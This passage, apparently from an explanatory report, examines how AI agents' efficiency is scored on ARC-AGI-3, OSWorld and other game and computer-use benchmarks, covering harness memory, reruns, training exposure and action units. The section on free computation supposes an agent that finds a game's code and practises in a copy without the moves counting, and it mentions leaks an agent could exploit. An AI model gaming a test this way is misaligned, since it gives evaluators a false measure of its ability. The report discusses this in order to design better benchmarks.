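2. The shortest route is no use if a guard stands on it. Astra put the rules for fighting into a separate program, `combat_solver.py`.
3. Patrols move, so a square that is safe on one turn may be deadly on the next. Astra modelled their movement in `patrol_solver.py`, so that it could plan when to enter a square as well as which way to go.
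4. Astra used `sync_state.py` to compare its predictions with what the game displayed. A mismatch meant that a rule was wrong or missing.

Without these programs, Astra would have had to test more routes by walking them and restart after every fatal mistake. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

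Agents don't need to write a simulator to play efficiently. Han and colleagues got their perfect score from Claude Opus 5 without one. The model looked at pictures of the game and reasoned in ordinary language, and that reasoning doesn't add to the move count either.

A more accurate simulator doesn't always save moves. Lehmann and colleagues compared four versions of their system, Tycho, using Claude Opus 4.8. The best version, which scored 88.5%, let the playing agent decide when to ask a helper to build or repair a program that simulates the game. Another version repaired the program automatically after every wrong prediction. Its programs reproduced the games much more accurately, but it scored only 83.1%. Each version was run once, so the gap could be chance. But there is good reason to expect such a result, because a program can correctly predict the result of every move and still leave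 out the player's goal.

### How memory changes the score

In July 2026, OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two changes to the harness. Sol kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the system condensed a long history instead of deleting the oldest part. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many tokens (the units of text used to measure a model's output). Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

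Once Sol could see its earlier reasoning, it used less reasoning per move and played better. An agent with a poor memory can therefore waste both computation and moves.

A small test in *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) shows how forgetting can cause either extra moves or failure. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, worked through 200 short artificial tasks. In each task, the model saw a fact early on and later had to pick it out from ten options.

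With the full history available, Luna always answered correctly. When the harness had deleted the fact needed for the answer but Luna could look it up again, Luna still always answered correctly but used about one extra step per task. When Luna couldn't look the fact up, it answered correctly only 15 times out of 200, no better than guessing.

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a model that forgets what a button does can press it again and lose one move. That extra move would be included in the move count but would not be reflected in the solve rate. If the model forgets something that appeared only once, it may have to restart the level.

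OpenAI reported only the combined effect of its two changes. Lencevicius tried to separate their effects by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and altering ARC Prize's harness step by step.

| Harness | Average score on four games |
|---|---|
| Standard: deletes old turns, invites the model to take notes | 9.2% |
| Condenses old turns, invites notes | 63.1% |
| Condenses old turns, no invitation to take notes | 36.3% |
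| Provider Adapter: condenses old turns, also keeps private reasoning, no invitation to take notes | 71.8% |

Condensing the history closed 86% of the gap between the two official harnesses, even though the model still couldn't see its earlier private reasoning. Removing the single sentence in the prompt that invites note-taking lowered the score by 27 points.

These figures are rough, because each comes from a single run per game. In ft09, two runs with the same Standard set-up scored 58% and 18%. Lencevicius also chose games on which the two harnesses had already performed very differently. The experiment is good evidence that memory matters in these games, but it can't show which part of the memory system matters most.

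Memory also makes computation more useful. Fox and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the public games with up to 500 moves per game. It averaged 24.0% with coding tools but no log of past moves, 23.1% with the log but no tools except one for reading files, and 41.2% with both the log and coding tools. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, the agent with both wrote a program that found routes of more than 50 moves, and it scored 100% in all five runs. With coding tools but no log, it averaged 34.2% on that game.

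Han and colleagues also found large gains from memory when they built up their harness piece by piece around GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 51.7% to 65.8% when Sol could continue past its context limit by condensing the conversation. Adding two files for notes raised it to 70.1%, and letting Sol look back at any earlier picture of the game raised it to 94.1%. A tool for reading exact pixel colours brought it to 99.0%. Adding the pieces in a different order might have changed the gain from each.

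### Astra's scores and costs

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, using both of its harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
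| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort. With effort set to none, there should be little or no private reasoning to keep, so most of the gain probably came from how the adapter handles long histories. That fits Lencevicius's finding that condensing the history closed most of the gap for Gemini.

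On the Standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because it reasoned in its visible replies instead, and the harness carries those forward.

On the Standard harness, the maximum effort setting had the highest score and cost the least. This may be because every move needs a new request to the model, so an agent that thinks harder and finishes sooner makes fewer requests. The Provider Adapter cost even less, and it used 49% fewer tokens in the cases that both harnesses solved.

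Cost is only a rough measure of computation, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed. In Lencevicius's artificial tasks, deleting old history reduced Luna's token use by at least 10% but roughly tripled or quadrupled the bill, because the shortened history no longer qualified for the discount.

ARC Prize puts the cost of human testing at $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, or 27 times as much. But Astra completed all or nearly all levels, while people failed more than half of the public games on average. If people do about as well on the semi-private games, each game they solve costs about $33 including the bonus, and each game Astra solves costs about ten times that.

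ARC Prize also priced the energy a player's brain uses at 0.067 cents per game. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's bill, which presumably covers hardware, staff and profit as well as electricity.

### One minimal interface or the maker's own

ARC Prize argues that models should face the same interface, whoever made them. The Standard harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and it does not want to reward the people who build harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a hand-built harness can raise the score without improving performance on anything else. The Duke harness, for example, did very well on one game and scored nothing on another.

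OpenAI argues that benchmarks should run a model the way customers use it. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a conversation, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex work that way. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions that it wasn't trained for and few users will encounter. OpenAI recommends letting models retain their reasoning and condense their histories when comparing them.

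OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument is strong when AI agents are compared with people. ARC Prize's human testers remembered what they were thinking from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions in which ARC Prize measured the human baseline. Nobody has measured how well people would play if they lost every thought they hadn't written down.

ARC Prize's objection to hand-built harnesses also applies less to these two settings, because OpenAI didn't design them for puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will become part of the models' own services. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. Outside researchers first added it to existing models, and AI companies later built it into theirs.

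The Standard harness has the advantage of a common interface, which removes some of the differences between makers' systems. When two models use their makers' own memory systems, a difference between their scores could come from either the models or the memory. The tester also can't inspect the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. Some differences could remain even with the common interface, since a model could use hidden tools on its maker's servers with either harness.

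ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. This is the right choice, because a buyer who will use the model maker's memory system needs the Provider Adapter score, while the Standard score shows how well a model performs without that system. Astra's two scores differed by 37 points.

### NVIDIA's AVO and credit for the score

Outside harnesses make it even harder to tell how much of a score is due to the model. NVIDIA reported in August 2026 that its agent system, Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), had scored 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5, finishing all 183 levels in 6,624 moves.

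NVIDIA originally built AVO to speed up software for graphics processors. In one project, it worked for seven days, explored more than 500 approaches and produced 40 versions of a program. AVO keeps a lasting record of earlier attempts and their results, and a supervisor suggests another approach after a long stretch without progress. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept this core and replaced the tools and tests. The model received each screen as rows of text, and the harness did not require it to write a simulator.

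NVIDIA's headline compares AVO's 100% with a "30% model baseline", which is the 30.16% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports at high reasoning effort. But the *Schema* paper lists that figure as a semi-private score, while AVO played the public games. Han and colleagues calculated from ARC Prize's game-by-game results that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public set, so the gain on the same set is about 59 points instead of 70. NVIDIA acknowledges that the two tests also used different reasoning settings, and that the difference doesn't measure AVO's own contribution.

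NVIDIA also compared AVO with Han and colleagues' harness, which it said took 7,542 moves with the same model. Their October paper reports 7,302, which reduces AVO's lead from 12% to 9%. Tycho finished in 6,641 moves with Opus 5, 17 more than AVO. Tycho lets the agent build a simulator, Han and colleagues' harness uses pictures, and AVO uses plain text. But all three keep a record of the game outside the model's limited context, which may matter more than their differences.

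### Low counts from prior exposure

An agent can also use few moves because it or its developers already knew something about the game. The extreme case is ARC Prize's replay program, which scores 100% on the public games without learning anything.

Models can also benefit from having seen a benchmark or similar tasks during training. ARC Prize found a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older ARC puzzles, where numbers stand for colours. The model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt contained neither the colour code nor the benchmark's name. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could go further by generating many similar tasks and training a model on them. ARC Prize believes this happened with the two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not.

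Training on the released games can't explain all the high scores. *Schema* lists a training cutoff of February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a month before the benchmark came out, and Sol still scored 100% with Tycho. Three of the games had been public since the 2025 preview, but the other 22 were new. Claude Opus 5 (May 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (April 2026) have later cutoffs, so their training data could include discussions or recordings of the public games.

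Developers can also learn from the public games while designing a harness. Lehmann and colleagues compared their four versions of Tycho on all 25 games, chose the highest-scoring one, and then tested it with stronger models on the same games. The chosen design may suit these games better than other games, even though this process doesn't give the agent any solutions.

Testers have several ways to limit these advantages, but each one leaves gaps.

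| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Private games | Replaying known solutions | Training on similar games, and leaks through the model makers' servers |
| Private games that differ from the public ones | Tuning a model or harness to the public games | General practice at games of this kind |
| One prompt and no added tools | Hints and strategies from harness builders | Tools that run unseen on the maker's servers |
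| A new agent and an empty workspace for each run | Using notes from earlier runs | What the model learned in training, and what its developers learned from earlier runs |

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) describes safeguards for baseline1, the agent Rodionov built and *OPINE-World* used for comparison. Because baseline1 has wide access to the computer it runs on, Rodionov looked for ways it could pick up information it wasn't supposed to have. Rodionov closed the leaks found in earlier versions of the harness and started every playthrough with a new agent and no files from earlier games.

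ARC Prize doesn't release the private games for general research, so the perfect scores for Tycho, AVO and Han and colleagues' harness all come from the public set. Astra's 99.9% is stronger evidence of learning, because it comes from games that ARC Prize designed to differ from the public ones and has never published. But ARC Prize can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so it can't rule out heavy practice on similar games. Chollet's formula would count that practice as knowledge the learner already had and lower the learner's rating, but RHAE doesn't adjust for it.

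### Keeping the best of several runs

Developers can also raise a score without making the agent any better at learning, by running each game more than once and keeping the best result. Suppose an agent has an even chance of scoring 100% or 0% on each run. Its average is 50%, but keeping the better of two runs raises the expected score to 75%.

Keeping the best of several runs can raise scores a lot. In Fox and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on single runs and scored 60.1% when they took the best of five for each game. Claude Fable 5, which had less room to improve, scored 94.6% in one pass with a limit of 2,000 moves per game, and 97.4% after they reran some of the games and kept the better results. Fox and colleagues label the single-run and best-run scores separately.

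The first reported *Schema* score, 98.98%, also involved reruns. According to Lehmann and colleagues, its developers played every game with Claude Opus 4.8, reran those below 80% with the stronger Fable 5, and kept the better run of each. Rerunning only the low-scoring games gives most of the benefit of rerunning them all, because the other scores have little room to improve.

RHAE counts only the moves in the run that the developers keep. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on every level in each of five runs. Its official score is 100%, but counting all five runs would give it five times as many moves as a person and a score of 4%. That would be too harsh if the runs shared no information, since the discarded runs didn't help the agent play. Averaging the runs is fairer and closer to the human baseline, which comes from one attempt per person.

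Even official results can involve some selection. Astra's 99.9% is the highest of six Provider Adapter scores, one for each level of effort. It came from the high effort setting, and the two settings above that scored 98.6% and 98.4%, so part of its lead may be luck. The effect is small here because all six scores are above 96%. ARC Prize published all six, and Lehmann and colleagues ask for the same openness from everyone: "The protocol must be stated alongside the score."

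### Whether free computation defeats the measure

Computation can help an agent learn more from each result, by ruling out more explanations or choosing a more informative next move, and a test of learning from limited experience should reward that. Not counting computation would undermine the measure if computation let an agent find out about a game without playing it. In ls20, however, the agent could not have discovered that the key turns blue, no matter how long it searched its first program.

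The move count fails as a measure of experience if the agent can learn about the game outside the counted moves. Suppose a coding agent finds the game's program on the computer and plays a thousand practice moves in a copy. Each move gives it new information from the game, but none of them count. The same problem arises when an agent has notes from earlier runs. The move count is therefore a good measure of how much experience an agent needed only if the game is new to the agent and the tester has blocked these other sources of information.

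When those conditions are met, leaving computation uncounted narrows what the move count measures but doesn't make it useless. A low count shows that an agent needed little experience of the game, but not that it learned at low cost. Lehmann and colleagues estimate that Tycho's perfect run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4,470, while a later version of Rodionov's agent cost between $13,600 and $15,500 to score 98.97% with the same model. Their RHAE scores differ by about one point, although Rodionov's agent cost about three times as much.

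Whether that matters depends on how much time or money a real trial takes. A chemist whose experiments take a week each would pay for more computing to avoid a few of them. ARC Prize's leaderboard plots each score against the cost of the run, which helps with such choices.

Leaving computation uncounted also limits what a comparison with people can show. The human testers couldn't check thousands of simulated routes before choosing one. If an agent with coding tools matches their move counts, it needed no more experience than they did, but it may have needed far more calculation to use that experience.

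## Comparing agents across different environments

An agent that scores 60% for efficiency on one benchmark may be more efficient than one that scores 80% on another. The scores are comparable only if the testers counted the same kind of action, used the same kind of reference player, penalised extra actions in the same way, stopped runs at the same point and gave the agents the same information.

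An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 can change a lot, even if its play doesn't, when the reference player, penalty, cut-off, unit of action or information given changes.

### The unit of action

Suppose a room has a row of levers 18 squares from the entrance, and one of them opens the exit. Agent A walks straight to the levers and finds the right one on its second pull. Agent B also walks straight there but needs 12 pulls. Agent C wanders for 33 squares before it reaches the levers, then needs two pulls.

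In one version of the task, each key press moves the agent one square. In the other, the agent can give the single command "go to the levers", and the game finds the route.

| Agent | Actions with single key presses | Actions with whole commands |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 + 2 = 20 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| B | 18 + 12 = 30 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| C | 33 + 2 = 35 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

B takes 1.5 times as many actions as A with key presses, and 4.3 times as many with commands. If the tester uses A's count as the reference and squares the ratio of A's count to B's, B's score drops from 44% with key presses to 5% with commands. B also beats C with key presses but loses to it by a wide margin with commands. Whole commands reduce the number of actions and also handle the walking, which is the only thing C does badly.

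The same problem affects tests of computer-use agents, which operate desktop software with a mouse and keyboard. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 combinations of model and settings on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer jobs. Many of these agents can send several actions in one batch, so clicking on a field, typing a name and pressing Enter can count as three actions or as one batch. Typing counts as one action however long the text is.

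| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Batches per task | Actions per task | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 7.1 | 19.9 | 127 s | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 16.6 | 20.0 | 127 s | $0.11 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, medium | 89.6% | 19.4 | 23.3 | 199 s | $0.94 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 11.7 | 53.6 | 444 s | $0.50 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, has the same score as Gemini 3.7 Flash. It used 40% fewer batches but 2.3 times as many actions, so which model looks more efficient depends on whether batches or actions are counted.

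The same model can look more or less efficient depending on the unit counted. When Aggarwal and colleagues made Astra look at a new screenshot after every action, its score stayed at 91.6%. Its actions fell from 19.9 to 16.5 per task, perhaps because it could see sooner when something had worked. But its batches of actions rose from 7.1 to 16.5 per task, and it took 44% longer.

The better unit depends on what the tester wants to measure. An agent sees the result of a batch of actions only at the end, so the number of batches is closer to how often it received new evidence. Counting single actions is a better guide to risk, because any click in a batch could delete something.

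A benchmark's designers can reduce the problem by keeping all actions about the same size. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested some models twice on the same browser games, once with raw keys and mouse clicks and once with named commands such as "move left". Each reply could contain only one command, and no command could bundle several decisions. The results barely differed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 38.3% progress towards its goals with raw controls and 39.3% with named commands, while ByteDance's Seed-1.8 made 39.8% and 39.0%. The two models swap places, but when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark ten times with other models, progress typically varied by about a point, so the swap could be chance.

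### Limits on actions, lives and time

GameWorld has 170 tasks in 34 games and allows 100 actions per task. It reports the share of tasks completed and the average progress towards the target. An agent that finishes in 30 actions gets no more credit than one that needs 90. If the character dies, the game restarts and the agent continues with its remaining actions. The prompt explains the rules and controls, so the benchmark mostly tests how well the agent plays.

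The best agent in the original test, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, completed 21.2% of the tasks. Two computer-science postgraduates played under the same limit. The one new to the games completed 55.3%, and the one who had studied the rules and practised completed 77.1%. Two people are too few to establish a reliable human baseline, but the gap between them shows how much the choice of reference player matters. Han and colleagues have since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, using their VISTA harness, beat the less experienced player's results.

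Even the same action limit can allow different amounts of play. GameWorld normally pauses while the model thinks, and each action usually lasts between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, so 100 actions cover 20 to 50 seconds of play. In a real-time version, the game keeps running between actions. One of the Qwen models made 31.4% progress in the paused version and 33.2% in real time. Its 100 actions were spread over a much longer game in real time, so the higher score isn't evidence that it plays better under pressure.

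*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) does not score efficiency. It has 70 text games with hidden rules and goals, each with 1 to 16 levels. The player has a limited number of steps per level and loses a life if they run out. Exploration within the limit carries no penalty, because the designers want players to set up experiments that don't lead directly to the goal. Many of the games also have a "creative mode", a sandbox where steps don't count towards the level's limit.

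In one game, the player has learned to build a bridge but meets a barrier three times too wide for it. In creative mode, the player discovers that standing on a certain symbol makes the bridge three times as long. By then the real level can no longer be won, so the player does nothing until the steps run out, restarts and crosses. A move count would penalise this player for the experiment, which was the right thing to do, and for the waiting, which was just the way to restart.

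Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model in the original test. GPT-6 Astra later won all 21 public games with the Schema harness.

*Schema* describes MazeBench as a single three-dimensional maze of 256 rooms containing 100 gems, and measures progress by the gems collected and the rooms visited. The human baseline is the top 50 players on the leaderboard, who collected a median of 29 gems and averaged 65,876 actions and 37 hours of play. GPT-6 Astra, again with the Schema harness, collected 33 gems in 27,819 actions. Matching these players is harder than matching a typical newcomer, so the "human median" on MazeBench is a different standard from the one on ARC-AGI-3.

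AI GameStore, a set of games adapted from ones made for people, limits time instead of actions and compares the player's score with the human median. Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA on ten of AI GameStore's browser games and reported that it beat the human median. A slow player has fewer chances to act under a time limit, so the result depends on whether the clock runs while the model computes its next action.

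### What the agent knows and sees

The information an agent is given about an environment can affect its score more than any scoring rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 DiG-bench games when it had to discover the rules. When Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, without any advice on strategy, it won 69 and almost stopped using creative mode. An efficiency score from a benchmark that explains its rules, such as GameWorld, therefore can't be compared with one from a benchmark that hides them.

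The way a game is displayed also matters. The DiG-bench team rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close as they could. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, cleared every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, but the medians were almost the same, at 24 and 23, so the difference in the averages must come from a few long levels. The comparison suggests that changing the display can remove people's advantage in moves. It can't show how much of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty is visual, because it used the best run on each game and some of the original puzzles are too spatial to turn into text exactly.

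The timing of screenshots can change how many actions an agent takes. Desktop test systems usually wait about two seconds after each action before sending the agent a screenshot. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the wait, Astra sometimes received a screenshot taken before a window had opened and had to look again. Its actions rose from 19.1 to 27.1 per task and its total time from 90 to 99 seconds, while its score barely changed.

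Faults in the test software can also add actions. The same team checked 94 kinds of mouse and keyboard input in a widely used setup and found that 11 failed. In one case, the agent typed "<" and the computer received ">". An agent that notices and corrects such an error uses extra actions even though it made no mistake.

### Comparing computer-use agents with people

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports how many steps a person needs for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Two computer-science students wrote down the shortest sequence of actions they could find for each task, checked each other's work and carried out every sequence to make sure it succeeded. A second version groups actions that a person could do without looking at the screen again. Spreadsheet tasks averaged 13.2 single actions or 4.5 groups, while tasks in the image editor GIMP averaged 2.8 actions or 2.0 groups.

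These counts come from people who already knew the solution, so they are closer to optimal play than to ARC-AGI-3's baseline of first attempts.

The benchmark's Weighted Efficiency Score (WES) combines success, steps and a penalty for slow failures:

WES = (1/n) × Σ r × (human steps ÷ agent steps) × (1 − average steps on failed tasks ÷ step limit)

n is the number of tasks, and r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The last bracket multiplies the whole sum, so an agent that uses half its allowance before failing loses half its score. The table shows seven of the 16 agents, with scores based on single actions.

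| Agent | Step limit | Success rate | WES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 40.3% | 14.4% |
| InfantAgent | 50 | 35.0% | 8.4% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 50 | 34.5% | 6.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 100 | 26.5% | 6.6% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 23.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o with screenshots and a text outline of the screen | 15 | 10.9% | 8.5% |

The ranking changes when the score accounts for steps. UI-TARS-72B-DPO rises from sixth to third, passing three agents that solved more tasks, and this version of GPT-4o rises from tenth to fourth. The top two agents keep their places, and Abhyankar and colleagues describe the order as largely preserved. Using grouped actions lowers nearly all the scores but leaves the order the same.

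GPT-4o rose to fourth place despite failing nine tasks in ten, largely because it failed quickly, which shows a weakness in the formula. Its WES is 78% of its success rate, so unless its step counts were below the human ones, the failure penalty can't have exceeded 22% of that rate. Its failed attempts therefore lasted about three steps on average.

Each agent has its own step limit, which creates another problem. Suppose an agent always gives up after 25 steps when it can't do a task. With a limit of 50, the penalty multiplies its score by 0.5, but with a limit of 100, it multiplies it by 0.75. The developers could therefore raise the score by 50% by raising a limit that the agent never reaches.

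The failure penalty also affects the paper's best-known finding, that the leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The agents do waste steps, but these figures don't measure how many, because they are the best agent's success rate divided by its two WES scores and so include the penalty. If that agent used half its allowance on failed tasks, the penalty would account for most of the 2.7, and its successful runs would be only about a third longer than the human ones.

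Aggarwal and colleagues' 2026 benchmark covers the same subject but doesn't use human step counts or a combined score. By then, several models had passed OSWorld's human success rate of 72.4%, so speed and cost had become more useful for comparing them. The results don't give a single ranking by steps, because agents with equal scores rank differently depending on whether one counts batches or actions.

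### The selection trap

Measuring efficiency only on solved tasks can make an agent that solves only easy ones look more efficient than it is, although it avoids the problem that failed tasks have no finishing count. For example, a benchmark might have five easy tasks, which take a person 10 actions each, and five hard ones, which take a person 50 each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions on each easy task | 10 | 8 |
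| Actions on each hard task | never solves it | 100 |
| Average efficiency on the tasks it solved | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Average efficiency on the tasks both solved | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Average efficiency, counting unsolved tasks as 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

B is faster on every easy task and also solves the hard ones, but A has the higher average score on solved tasks because B's average includes five hard tasks that A didn't solve. On the five tasks that both agents solved, B scores higher. A report of that comparison also needs to give the number of tasks each agent solved, or readers won't know that B solved five more.

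Averaging actions over every task, including failures, makes an agent that gives up early look efficient. On 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 201 actions at low reasoning effort and 253 at medium. On the tasks it fully completed at every effort level, it averaged 172 actions at low effort and 158 at medium. There were only five such tasks, so this reversal is weak evidence about how the two settings compare.

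Comparisons have few shared tasks when agents are weak or the tasks are hard. OSWorld 2.0 workflows are demanding, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Astra fully completed 13 of the 52 tasks at all four of its effort levels, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completed two at all five of its levels. Kimi K3 had no task that it completed at all three of its levels. Adding an agent or setting to a comparison can shrink the shared set but never enlarge it. Comparing agents two at a time can keep more tasks, but each pair then has its own set, and the results may not form a consistent ranking.

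The shared tasks are also usually the easy ones. On the DiG-bench levels that both Gemini 3.1 Pro and people beat, Gemini took 46 steps on average and people took 49, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini was still worse at these games overall, since it won only 18 of the 70 and people had won them all. The step counts show only that it wasn't slower on the levels it could solve.

Counting failures as zero, as RHAE and WES both do, avoids the trap and uses every task, but it mixes slow successes with failures.

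### Four ways to report the results

A combined score gives a single ranking and makes it hard for an agent to gain by skipping difficult tasks. But the ranking depends on how heavily the score's designers penalise extra actions, and, as with SPL, very different agents can get the same score.

Reporting success and efficiency side by side would show the difference between such agents. Readers would still have to decide which matters more, and the selection trap would return unless the efficiency figure covers shared tasks. GameWorld instead reports success and progress, which can show that an agent got close to finishing but not how many actions it used.

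Another option is to show the success rate at several action budgets. Two invented agents might do this:

| Action budget per task | Agent A solves | Agent B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 44% | 45% |
| 200 | 45% | 80% |

Agent A is better when actions are scarce, and agent B is better when they are plentiful. Neither a single solve rate nor a single efficiency score would show the action budget at which B overtakes A. This method needs no human baseline or penalty formula, and it counts failures at every budget.

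On MazeBench, Schema and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, both using GPT-6 Astra, had each visited 95 rooms after 10,000 actions. After 20,673 actions, Schema had visited 133 rooms and collected 30 gems, while Codex had visited 113 and collected 23. A test that stopped at 10,000 actions would have shown no difference in exploration. But these were single runs, so some of the later gap may be luck.

A tester can usually get the whole curve from one long run of each task, by checking which tasks the agent had finished by each point. This doesn't work if the agent is told its limit, as in DiG-bench, which shows the player how many steps are left. An agent with 20 steps may take risks it wouldn't take with 200. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) uses more than one step budget, and treats an agent as weak if it can't solve all the training mazes within the lower one.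 The main drawback of a curve is that there is no overall winner when two curves cross, and many readers want one.

The fourth method plots success against money or time. Aggarwal and colleagues mark the agents on the frontier, meaning those that no other agent beats on both score and cost, or on both score and time. On the 50 OSWorld tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matched the best score for $0.11 a task, while Astra cost $0.71. On the harder OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Gemini at medium effort scored 59.9% for $2.91 a task, and Astra at high effort scored 75.0% for $7.39, so a buyer would need to know how much the extra 15 points are worth.

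Cost and running time reflect computation that a move count leaves out, and both can vary a lot for the same number of steps. Abhyankar and colleagues asked two agents to create a restricted user account. One took 50 steps and just over 40 minutes. The other took 54 steps and almost twice as long, because it drafted several plans for every step and had another model choose between them. Late steps in a task can also take three times as long as early ones, because the model has to read a longer history each time.

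Running a model at lower effort can also make it slower. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 1,598 tokens per task at low effort, compared with 4,125 at medium. But at low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work, so it took 492 seconds instead of 268, and it scored 33.6% instead of 57.6%.

Prices and server speeds change, so a chart of cost or time goes out of date even if the agents stay the same, while an action count does not. A cost chart also can't show whether an agent got its result by better reasoning or by a bigger search, and Kim and Kim make the same point about all measures of resources. A cheap, fast agent can still make dangerous clicks along the way.

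Success at several budgets is the most informative of the four measures for comparing agents within one benchmark, and reporting cost beside it helps buyers. Testers can avoid choosing between measures by publishing the action count for every task and marking the failures. Readers can then calculate a combined score, a comparison on shared tasks or a curve of success against budget.

### When to penalise actions

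Penalizing agents for each action makes sense when actions in their real job take time or money, or can't be undone, like sending a payment or an email. In Abhyankar and colleagues' tests, one agent spent 18 steps clicking in the wrong part of the screen while trying to make Bing a browser's default search engine. That loop alone took 27 minutes and cost $8.47, so the agent was inefficient even if it eventually succeeded.

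The penalty makes less sense when trials take little time or compute and the agent can undo them, as when a coding assistant runs tests on a copy of the code. DiG-bench's free creative mode suits such work better.

Many jobs mix harmless trials with serious mistakes, and a plain action count treats both the same. One DiG-bench game shows a better approach. The player can ask whether a string of letters obeys a hidden rule, and must then classify new strings in a quiz, where each wrong answer loses a life. An agent that asks 40 questions and makes no mistakes in the quiz has used far more actions than one that asks 5 and gets three answers wrong. The first agent would rank below the second if scored by moves, but above it if scored by lives lost.

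Counting lost lives can also help distinguish between strong agents. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, the basic harness won 11 of the 21 public DiG-bench games and lost 96 lives, while the Schema harness won 19 and lost 34. Testers of office agents could similarly count deletions, payments and sent messages separately from clicks and scrolling, and penalise only the mistakes that someone would have to fix.
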